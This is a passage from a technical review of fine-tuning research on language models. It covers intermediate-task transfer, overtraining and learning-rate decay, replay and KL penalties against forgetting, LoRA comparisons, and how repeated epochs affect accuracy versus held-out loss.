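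If specific skills transfer, an intermediate task should help most when it resembles the target, whereas if the benefit is a generally better starting point, a good intermediate task should help with most targets. In *Where to start?*, Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) used 22 classification datasets as both intermediate and target data, with five seeds per pair, and measured accuracy on the target test sets. Only about one in six of the intermediate models was a better starting point than plain RoBERTa.

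Similarity mattered, but less than the general quality of the starting model. NLI models improved other NLI tasks by 0.6 points on average, while models trained on unrelated tasks made NLI results more than 2 points worse. But the NLI models helped a mixed group of tasks even more, by 1.3 points. Choshen and colleagues could predict much of the gain with a formula that has no term for the particular pair:

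gain ≈ (b + t) × t′

Here b is a number for the starting model, and t and t′ are numbers for the target dataset. The mean squared error was 4.2, compared with 9.6 for randomly shuffled gains. This favours the second account, though specific transfer may explain some of the remaining error.

When they increased the target set from 50 to 1,600 examples, the average gain fell. On three targets it went from positive to negative and then rose back towards zero. More intermediate data made good intermediate tasks more helpful and bad ones more harmful.

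A developer cannot identify a good starting model by its score on the intermediate task. Twenty models trained on MNLI all scored between 86.5% and 87.5% on it, but their average scores after further fine-tuning ranged from 74.5% to 79%. Yang and Park found the same problem with source loss. Choshen and colleagues had more success when they trained only a new head on MNLI for each of 66 downloaded models and ranked the models by the result. Fine-tuning only the top three lost at most 1.6 points on any target compared with trying all 66.

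When there are several intermediate tasks, their order can matter too. In *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained CodeBERT, a model for program code, on sequences of two to four programming tasks. The model's score on the last task ranged from 4% worse to 6% better than when it was trained on that task alone. Their smallest dataset had 11,500 examples, so the effect might differ when data is scarce.

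### TANDA: the same task on more general data

In *TANDA*, Garg, Vu and Moschitti (2019) used the same task in both steps, which removed most of the uncertainty about the intermediate task. The model judges whether a candidate sentence answers a question. For the first step they built ASNQ, a general dataset with 57,242 questions and about 20 million question-sentence pairs. The second step used a small dataset and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate in the first step.

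The two target datasets were WikiQA, with 8,672 training pairs, and TREC-QA, with 53,417. The measure was mean average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks every correct sentence above every wrong one. All models started from BERT-base and were tested on data from the target datasets.

| Training after BERT's pretraining | WikiQA | TREC-QA |
|---|---|---|
| General dataset only | 0.884 | 0.823 |
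| Target data only | 0.813 | 0.857 |
| General dataset, then target data | 0.893 | 0.912 |
| Both merged | – | 0.898 |

For WikiQA, nearly all of the benefit came from the general dataset, probably because both datasets take their answers from Wikipedia. TREC-QA is less similar to ASNQ, and there the model needed both steps. Merging the datasets did almost as well as the two-step method, even though the target examples made up only about a quarter of one per cent of the mixture. With 68 test questions, the gap of 0.014 could easily be due to chance. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a better-weighted mixture might match the two-step method.

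They also tested the method with errors in the target data, by flipping the labels of 20% of the WikiQA training pairs. The score of direct fine-tuning fell from 0.813 to 0.629, while the two-step score fell only from 0.893 to 0.870. But fine-tuning on the general dataset alone scored 0.884, so the second step lowered the score in this case. On TREC-QA, the second step still helped with 20% wrong labels, raising the score from 0.823 to 0.891.

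The most informative results on generalisation come from questions to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The target set had 25,226 questions, and 20 to 25% of its labels were wrong. The researchers tested on three separate, carefully labelled samples. The table shows how often the top-ranked sentence was correct, averaged over two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa.

| Test sample | Target data only | General dataset only | Both steps |
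|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa questions, similar search system to the target data | 56.4% | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| Alexa questions, commercial search engine | 46.7% | 47.5% | 53.9% |
| Questions from the general dataset's source, new candidate sentences | 58.4% | 58.9% | 64.3% |

Adding the small target dataset to the general dataset raised accuracy by 12.6 points on the sample most like the target data. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points on the sample that used a different search engine, and by 5.4 points on the sample with questions like those in the general dataset. The small dataset helped beyond its own distribution, but about half as much. However, none of these samples is fully unseen, since each shares its questions or its search system with a training set.

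### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports cases where a longer first stage, which normally gives a better model, gave a worse starting point for fine-tuning. The researchers took saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on general question-answering tests. It then performed at the level of a model with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

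AlpacaEval measures the skill taught by the fine-tuning data, so it is close to a test of the target task. The question-answering tests fall outside the fine-tuning distribution, but they mainly measure what the model learned in pretraining. The drop on the question-answering tests is therefore evidence of forgetting, and the study does not separate forgetting from failure on data that neither stage covered.

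The proposed cause is that longer pretraining makes the model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this without fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models. The noise did steadily more damage as pretraining got longer. At first the model improved faster than the damage grew, but later the damage grew faster, so the source loss after adding noise fell and then rose.

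Their linear model shows how this can happen. The network multiplies two d by d matrices and learns the features of the task one after another, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives the noise one more thing to disturb, and if γ is the standard deviation of the noise, this adds 2dγ²σ. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.8. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1.6 in noise damage, for a net reduction of 2.4. A feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by only 0.25 and adds 0.4, for a net increase of 0.15. Once pretraining reaches features this weak, continuing it makes the disturbed model worse, although it still improves the undisturbed one.

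Small models showed the same pattern when fine-tuned, although fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does. The researchers pretrained models with 30 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and chose the fine-tuning learning rate that gave the best target result. With enough pretraining, the source loss after fine-tuning rose for models fine-tuned on school mathematics, code, film reviews and RTE. The target loss also rose on two of the six tasks. A lower learning rate could keep the source loss from rising, but sometimes the models then learned the target less well.

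OLMo-7B showed no such decline after 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have reached the turning point, because it was trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B on images and text, its score on the target task kept improving with longer pretraining, while its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell.

### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

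Later OLMo-1B checkpoints have trained on more tokens, but also at lower learning rates, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this lowering, known as decay, is responsible. To estimate what they call sharpness, they measured how much a model's predictions change when small random noise disturbs its weights.

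SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, is a useful case because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning, which Rofin and colleagues measured on six tests of general ability, increased suddenly at the same point. If the number of tokens were the cause, both should have risen gradually. The researchers note that this correlation does not prove that decay causes the problem.

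Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied the learning rate decay directly. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights under several schedules, then fine-tuned each on the same instruction data, using the best learning rate they found for it. The table compares the models trained without decay with the best model trained with decay, chosen separately for each measure.

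| Model | Pretraining loss | General tests before fine-tuning | Average of three tests after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

The models trained without learning-rate decay performed worse before fine-tuning and better after it. The three tests after fine-tuning measured instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, so the average combines a target skill with broader abilities. The advantage of training without decay was slight for the smaller model, but results were similar when a further training stage was added before fine-tuning. In that setting, keeping the learning rate constant throughout gave advantages of 0.8 and 1.1 points.

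Learning-rate decay is probably not the whole explanation. In the experiments with 30-million-weight models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet the models with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. A longer run spends more steps at low rates, so those experiments do not fully separate the effect of decay from that of longer pretraining either. A developer choosing between checkpoints of the same model should fine-tune an earlier one as well as the final one, because the checkpoint that scores better before fine-tuning may not be better afterwards.

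### Primacy bias

The content of the first stage may also leave a model less able to learn what comes later. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias. They compare two models with N weights. One starts on the target distribution and the other on different data, after which both go through an identical second stage. The measure is the difference in target loss that remains after long training:

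Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [ℓ(θ_other(t)) − ℓ(θ_target(t))]

Here ℓ is the loss on held-out target data, and θ_other(t) and θ_target(t) are the weights of the two models after t steps. A positive value means starting on other data did lasting harm.

The language models had 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Each was first trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, then on a mixture of 75% English and 25% of one of the other kinds of data. At every size, models that started on something other than English ended with a higher English loss than those that started on English. Because the second stage was as long as the first, the experiment provides little direct evidence about fine-tuning on a small dataset. It also measured loss only on the kinds of text used in training.

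Even for long second stages, the result may have a simpler explanation. The models that began with English took more than twice as many training steps on English in total. The definition avoids this problem by letting training run until further steps make no difference. Harwani and Zheng consider their stages long enough, but the largest model saw only about 700 million bytes in each stage, less than one byte per weight, so more English would probably still have helped. Their image experiments are more convincing on this point because they trained until target performance had levelled off. In those experiments, early training on random labels did lasting harm to small networks but almost none to large ones.

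As a remedy, they propose Exposure Therapy, which from the start of training replaces a random 30% of steps with steps on a fixed sample of the later data. In the billion-weight models, this lowered both the English loss and the average loss over English and the other corpus. But the method also gave the models 50% more English steps and a more even balance between the two kinds of text, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

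### Showing the model the small dataset early

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked whether early exposure to a small dataset makes a model remember it better. Their models went through three stages:

1. Pretraining on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with or without some of the small dataset mixed in.
2. Training on the small dataset, such as texts about music, until the held-out loss stopped improving.
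3. Fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry.

In the main experiment, the models had 135 million weights and the music dataset had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens. After the second stage, the held-out music loss was nearly the same however much of the dataset the model had seen during pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more of it during pretraining had clearly lower music loss. Two models can therefore look equally good at release but differ in how much they forget when someone else fine-tunes them.

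The models with early exposure had seen more music text in total. To remove that difference, Feng and colleagues also gave every model one pass over the music data and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Models that saw more of it during pretraining had a higher music loss before the chemistry stage but a lower one after it. A developer who expects no further fine-tuning would therefore do better to save the small dataset for the second stage, while one who cares about the loss both before and after further fine-tuning would do better to divide it between the two stages.

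Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which a feature that is completely absent after pretraining can never appear later. Without early exposure to music, the network has no features specific to it, so the second stage has to alter features that other tasks share. The chemistry stage then alters the same features again and undoes part of what the network learned about music. Early exposure lets the network form separate music features. Chemistry inputs do not activate these features, so their gradients are zero and they do not change, like the features at right angles to the training data in Kumar and colleagues' analysis. Real networks can form new features during fine-tuning, so the separation is unlikely to be as complete.

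The advantage appeared in all four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data that they tried, and again in models with a billion weights. Models with early exposure also ended with lower loss on web text. Adding a little replay during the second stage helped further. They measured all of these losses on held-out parts of the three training datasets. The experiment therefore shows less forgetting of earlier data, but they did not test whether the separate features also help on an unseen distribution.

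Feng and colleagues showed each model the small dataset at most once during pretraining. With heavier repetition, a model can overfit the small dataset before fine-tuning begins. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes the held-out loss on the small dataset's distribution as the training loss, which falls as a power of the number of pretraining tokens, plus the gap between training and held-out loss, which grows as another power. Early mixing starts to hurt when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. A developer can fit both curves to a few short pilot runs to estimate how much of the small dataset to include, though the estimate is for target data only.

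## Experiments that mix earlier data into fine-tuning

Only someone who controls pretraining can show a model the small dataset early. A developer who starts from a finished model can still change the second stage, usually through replay, in which some of the fine-tuning steps use text like the source data. Bethune and colleagues describe a simple version. For each training sequence, the program draws from the source data with probability p and from the target data otherwise, then updates the weights as usual. On average, the model therefore minimises

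(1 − p) × target loss + p × source loss

The replayed text can be new to the model. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) draw fresh text from the source distribution, since web text is plentiful. If replay takes a share ρ of the steps and the number of target steps stays the same, the run becomes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. Replaying 1% therefore lengthens the run by about 1%, while replaying 50% doubles it.

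Most developers who release a model's weights keep its training data private, so replay often needs a substitute for the original data. Researchers have used public web text, public instruction datasets and text that the model itself generates.

### One per cent of source data

Bethune and colleagues did 1,500 fine-tuning runs, using five model sizes, five amounts of target data, five shares of replayed source data from 0 to 5%, and 12 kinds of target text. They measured each model at the checkpoint with the lowest held-out target loss. Without replay, performance on source data could fall sharply, especially in the smaller models. Replaying 1% prevented most of this forgetting, and in one typical run that was only about 600,000 tokens of source text.

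A single formula fits the source loss after fine-tuning:

source loss after = source loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + Bp) × N]^α + E

- D is the number of different target tokens. More target data means more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before its held-out target loss reaches the minimum, and so moves further from where it started.
- N is the number of weights in the model. Larger models forget less.
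- B sets how much replay helps. Replaying a share p has the same effect in the formula as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.
- E is a small rise that remains however large the model is. Pretraining ended at a very low learning rate, and training at a higher one undoes some of the benefit, even on pure source data.
- A, α and β are positive constants. The researchers fitted them, along with B and E, separately for each kind of target text.

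For a model with 109 million weights and 3 million target tokens, the published constants give these rises in source loss:

| Target data | B | Rise without replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 9,135 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Replay matters much more for the mathematics problems, which are unlike the web text of the first stage. For these problems, 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 92 times larger, compared with about 4 times larger for Wikipedia. Replay does not reduce E, which accounts for most of the remaining rise.

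The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total source loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.015, which is negligible next to the drop from 0.37 to 0.07 but is half the difference between the two Wikipedia figures.

### Gains on the target data

These small amounts of replay barely changed the target loss. Kotha and Liang replayed much more source data, at least a quarter of the second stage, and found that it can improve performance on the target.

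Their main models had 150 million weights and trained on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million distinct tokens were target data, which the models saw many times. The source data was C4, a collection of web text with code filtered out. The target datasets were FineMath (mathematics), StarCoder (code) and Flan (instructions). The researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data for the runs without replay, so they compared replay with a strong baseline. When they added replay to the second stage, they shortened the first to keep the total at 4 billion tokens.

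They express the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times more target data the baseline would need to reach the same loss. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Train a reference method on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fit the curve L(D) = a × D^b + c to its target loss.
2. For each method under comparison, find the D at which this curve reaches the method's loss. This is the method's effective data.
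3. Divide the effective data of the new method by that of the baseline.

Suppose the reference curve is L(D) = 1 + 2 × D^(−0.5), with D in millions of tokens. If fine-tuning without replay reaches a loss of 2.0, its effective data is 4 million tokens. If replay lowers the loss to 1.8, the effective data is 6.25 million tokens, and the data efficiency is 6.25/4, or 1.56. Fine-tuning without replay would need about 56% more target data to reach the same loss, assuming it benefits from extra data in the same way as the reference method.

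The table gives the measured gains. The first column compares fine-tuning with and without replay. The other two columns use a different baseline, in which both stages share one learning-rate schedule and the rate falls only in the last tenth of training.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay with a shared schedule | Shared schedule, best split of target data between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
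| Flan | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

The caption of the paper's opening figure lists 1.87 and 2.06 for FineMath, but the text lists them for Flan. The text is probably right, because only its values match the paper's later calculation that, on a logarithmic scale, replay alone achieves 67.4% of the possible gain for FineMath and 46.0% for Flan.

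For mathematics and code, replay was less important than the learning rate. Switching to the shared schedule without replay improved data efficiency by 2.77 times for Flan, 6.37 for FineMath and 9.92 for StarCoder. A developer who downloads a finished model cannot make this change, so Kotha and Liang ask model makers to release a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls.

Replay helped most when the first stage contained no target data. When three-quarters of the StarCoder data went into the first stage, replay no longer helped and could even hurt. Kotha and Liang infer that replay should help most with targets that are rare in pretraining, and they tested this on two models with 8 billion weights:

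- They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on recorded demonstrations of web navigation. Accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and mixing in public instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%. This worked better than replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset.
- They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying public web text improved accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning by up to 2%.

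All of these gains were measured on the target distribution or close to it. The web-navigation score comes from the dataset's validation and in-distribution test examples. The Basque questions differ in form from the training text but still test the language the training was meant to teach. Kotha and Liang also measured the loss on C4 and found less forgetting with replay, but they did not test a third distribution.

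### Why source data might help the target

One possible explanation is that replay smooths the start of fine-tuning. The training loss jumps in the first few steps, and the model needs time to recover. Replay could help by making the change of data less abrupt, or by adding steps that give the model more time to recover. Kotha and Liang consider this a hypothesis and have not shown that the jump does lasting harm.

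Another possible explanation is that replay reduces overfitting. They illustrate this with a linear regression on 400 input variables, where the correct weights for the target are close to those for the source. With fewer than 400 noisy target examples, the model fits the noise and can do worse than random guessing. Mixing in source examples greatly reduces the error. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, reduces it even more.

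If this carried over to language models, weight decay should work at least as well as replay, but in the experiments it hardly helped. However, weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, while the regression's ridge penalty keeps the model close to the pretrained weights, because the regression fits only what those weights leave unexplained. A fairer test would penalise the distance from the pretrained weights, as Boursier and Flammarion did in their small networks.

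The Basque results give some support to the overfitting explanation, because the improvement in loss shrank as the amount of Basque text grew, although the improvement in accuracy did not. Bethune and colleagues also saw small gains when target data were scarce. With 900,000 tokens of company emails, a little replay lowered the held-out target loss, but too much left the model with too little target training. They suggest that varied source text steers the model towards features that generalise better. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, replaying 10 or 20% slowed overfitting on music texts, but early exposure without replay still did much better.

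### Text from the model itself and the KL penalty

A language model can generate its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins every text and let it continue. Although its developers had trained it to chat, it produced text like its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

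The researchers then compared two ways of using replay text. The first is ordinary training, which treats the next token in the text as the correct answer. The second is a KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the theory section to measure how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's at each position. With the penalty, the training objective is the target loss plus λ times the average of this penalty over the replay text.

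Suppose the original model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3, and the generated text continues with "coffee". Ordinary training on that text raises the probability of "coffee" even if the fine-tuned model's probabilities still match the original's, whereas the KL penalty is then zero and has no effect. Over many samples from the original model, the two methods change the fine-tuned model in the same direction on average, but ordinary training is noisier.

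When the replay text comes from elsewhere, ordinary training teaches the model to imitate it, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to the model's predictions on it. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the KL penalty, the model forgot almost nothing, whether the replay text was its own or came from the pretraining data of OLMo 3. Ordinary training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay.

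In small models, replay also allowed faster training, because a high learning rate no longer caused the usual forgetting. A low rate reduces forgetting too, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

Even with a KL penalty, a model can run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The model pretrained on less data improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the other could improve in either language only by getting worse in the other. Earlier estimates put a language model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would give each of these models only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Limited capacity may contribute to the harm from long pretraining in OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3,000 tokens per weight. But Marek and colleagues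 inferred capacity from model size and loss without measuring the stored information, and most of their models had no more than 46 million weights.

### Which text to replay

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) compared several kinds of replay data in three chat models with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts from either biomedicine or energy and engineering. When they used replay, it made up half of the sequences in each training step. The table shows the average change in percentage points. Target gain is the improvement on reworded questions about the same facts, and forgetting is the average decline on five general tests.

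| Replay text | How the model learns from it | Target gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The target answers themselves | KL penalty | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text the model generates from the opening marker | KL penalty | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Ordinary training | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers to those instructions | Ordinary training | 15.0 | 3.1 |
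| The model's own answers to those instructions | KL penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 |

The choice of text mattered far more than the choice between ordinary training and a KL penalty. The KL penalty on the target answers did poorly, perhaps partly because it covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the other KL penalties.

Much of the forgetting was a change in how the models answered. The models were fine-tuned on answers about 30 tokens long, and without replay, their median answer on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. One model, asked for a letter to a friend, wrote a single sentence. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by only 0.4 points, because Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the model did not have to write anything. Multiple-choice tests alone, which Marek and colleagues used with Llama, could miss this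 damage, and so could the average loss on web text, which Bethune and colleagues used.

### Forgetting under LoRA

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still forget without replay. LoRA trains few numbers, but the product of its two small matrices is as large as the original weight matrix and can change every entry in it. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found severe forgetting even with very small datasets. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. The trained matrices were less than 0.5% of the size of the model.

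The average score on six general tests fell by 15.4 points, while the score on the target tasks rose by 2.5 points. The largest model's general score fell the most, from 68.3 to 47.4, below the 48.1 that the smallest model scored before fine-tuning. This contradicts Bethune and colleagues' formula, in which larger models forget less. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

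Riemer and colleagues then added public web text for ordinary next-token training, and a KL penalty on the target examples to keep the fine-tuned model's answers close to the original model's. The results below are averages over four model sizes, five tasks and seven seeds.

| Web sequences per target example | Weight of the KL penalty | Forgetting | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
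| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A weak penalty combined with replay removed most of the forgetting without reducing the target gain. A stronger penalty removed all of the forgetting but reduced the target gain by about 40%.

Some of Riemer and colleagues' results conflict with other studies. Web text from another source helped in their experiments, whereas similar text harmed the Llama model. A KL penalty on the target examples also worked well for them but had little effect in Shi and colleagues' study. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the model had generated, but it was not varied enough to help. Developers should therefore test a replay method on their own model before relying on it.

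Direct comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning also disagree on whether LoRA reduces forgetting. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several tasks in turn and forgot 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but its final average accuracy was 5 points lower with LoRA. Shi and colleagues also found less forgetting with LoRA (13.7 points instead of 28.1) but a much smaller target gain (5.1 instead of 15.2). In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), scores on two programming tests fell more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more, but they used the same low learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one.

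*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the learning rate. When each method used the rate that gave its best target result, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. But when the researchers tried many rates, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than the LoRA model. A lower learning rate also makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, so a fair comparison must measure forgetting at the same target gain. LoRA may still be a good choice among methods that train few weights. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), it had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

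Replay does not always prevent the damage from a second round of fine-tuning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested this on a reasoning model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions. A small amount of replay was enough when the later training was gentle. In a harsher test with answers that contained no reasoning, the model lost 39.6 points with replay and 72.9 without it.

### What replay does for data in neither set

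Most of these experiments measure performance on the target data and on abilities from earlier training. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) also tested on data that was in neither the fine-tuning set nor the replayed earlier data. They started from T0, which had learned to follow instructions from 50 datasets, and tested it on 12 others. Those 12 covered four kinds of task absent from the 50, including natural language inference and working out what a pronoun refers to.

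They then taught T0 to write headlines, simplify texts or compose haiku, one task at a time. Without replay, performance on the 12 unseen datasets collapsed. Replaying 0.25% of the examples from each of the 50 old datasets kept it almost stable, and replaying 1% kept it unchanged. Performance on the new task was the same in all three cases. These percentages are shares of the old datasets, while those of Bethune and colleagues are shares of the fine-tuning mixture, so the two are not comparable. Here, 1% means 1,000 examples from each old dataset, or about 50,000 in total, alongside at most 100,000 new ones.

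In this experiment, replay preserved T0's existing ability to generalise but did not make the model better on unseen data than it was before fine-tuning. The two-symbol language from the theory section shows why replay might even worsen performance on unseen data. Symbol A has a probability of 0.5 in the source data and 0.9 in the target data, so its probability in an equal mixture is 0.7. The table gives the loss on two unseen datasets for models that fit each distribution perfectly.

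| Model fits | Unseen data where A has probability 0.2 | Unseen data where A has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Equal mixture | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Target | 1.86 | 0.22 |

Replay brings the model back towards the source, which improves results on the first unseen dataset but worsens them on the second, where fine-tuning had helped.

Real text is less restrictive, because a model can distinguish a clinical note from a web page and respond to each differently. With enough capacity, it can therefore learn the target without changing its behaviour on the source. But the training data do not determine which behaviour it will use on an input that resembles neither. A KL penalty directly constrains the model only on the replayed text, and affects its behaviour on other inputs only through shared weights.

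Shi and colleagues' general tests cover the same kinds of material as their replay data, which included instructions, mathematics and code. They note that nobody has tested whether their method also preserves abilities missing from the replay data, such as handling long documents or refusing harmful requests. A developer who knows that such an ability matters can add examples of it to the replay data, but then needs a different dataset to test generalisation to unseen data.

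## Experiments that change the size of the small dataset and the number of passes over it

In Bethune and colleagues' runs, repeated passes over the target data eventually raised the held-out target loss. Developers usually conclude from such a rise that the model is getting worse at its task and that training should stop. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) puts the start of overfitting in conventional SFT between the second and fourth epochs.

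That conclusion is often wrong, because accuracy can keep improving for many epochs after the held-out loss has begun to rise.

### Why accuracy can improve while the loss gets worse

Accuracy, unlike the loss, depends only on whether the model ranks the correct answer first, not on how much probability it gives that answer. Suppose a model answers ten two-option questions before and after some extra epochs.

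| | Right answers | Probability of the correct option when right | Probability of the correct option when wrong | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| After | 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

After the extra epochs, the model gets one more question right, but its loss has risen by almost half. The two remaining mistakes account for nearly all of the loss, with a loss of 4.6 each, because the model has become too confident. Flattening its probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce the loss to 0.50, lower than before the extra epochs, without changing any answers.

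Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, observed something similar in pretraining. They trained a model with a billion weights for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both the right and the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, but it rose faster on the wrong ones, so the gap between the two kept widening.

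When a model writes out a solution, held-out loss can also be high even though the answer is right, because the loss measures the probability the model assigns to one reference solution and most problems have several correct ones. For example, 6 × 17 can be worked out as 60 + 42 or as 120 − 18. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* that training on a reference raises the probability of its next token and lowers that of every alternative, including tokens that begin an equally good solution. A heavily trained model can therefore assign a very low probability to a held-out reference solution and still reach the right answer another way.

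They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 coding examples and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. After ten epochs, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the reference solutions had risen from 1.7 to 4.1, but it also solved more of the problems, up from 38% to 51%. They report the same pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. That result is weak evidence because the model never scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

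### Repetition against new data

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed number of training steps is better used on new examples or on repeating old ones. The examples were long worked solutions, in which the model reasons for up to thousands of tokens before it answers, and they covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

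The researchers drew nested sets of 200 to 51,200 examples and trained on them for 1 to 256 epochs, with one example per step and at most 51,200 steps. Each combination was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. They used three base models and tested them on GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. AIME is close to the target data, which included mathematics, while GPQA is further from it.

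The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the three tests for runs of 51,200 steps. The figure in brackets is the training-token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers for which the model's top prediction is correct.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (76) | 15.0 (77) | 8.4 (77) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84) | 25.4 (84) | 21.8 (89) |
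| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92) | 33.4 (92) | 29.1 (96) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98) | 37.6 (98) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. Its held-out loss rose substantially with more epochs, so by the usual rule it was overfitting even as its test scores improved. Differences of a few points mean little, because each setting had only one run and AIME has few questions. The gap between 1 and 16 epochs is far larger in all three models.

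Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until training-token accuracy approaches 100%. This works for Olmo3-7B, whose test accuracy levels off at about the point where it has memorised the training set. It works less well for Qwen3-4B, whose test accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs, when training-token accuracy was 96%, and then fell to 12.4%. Waiting for 100% would have lowered test accuracy by 6 points. High training-token accuracy is therefore more useful as a warning that further repetition is risky than as a target.

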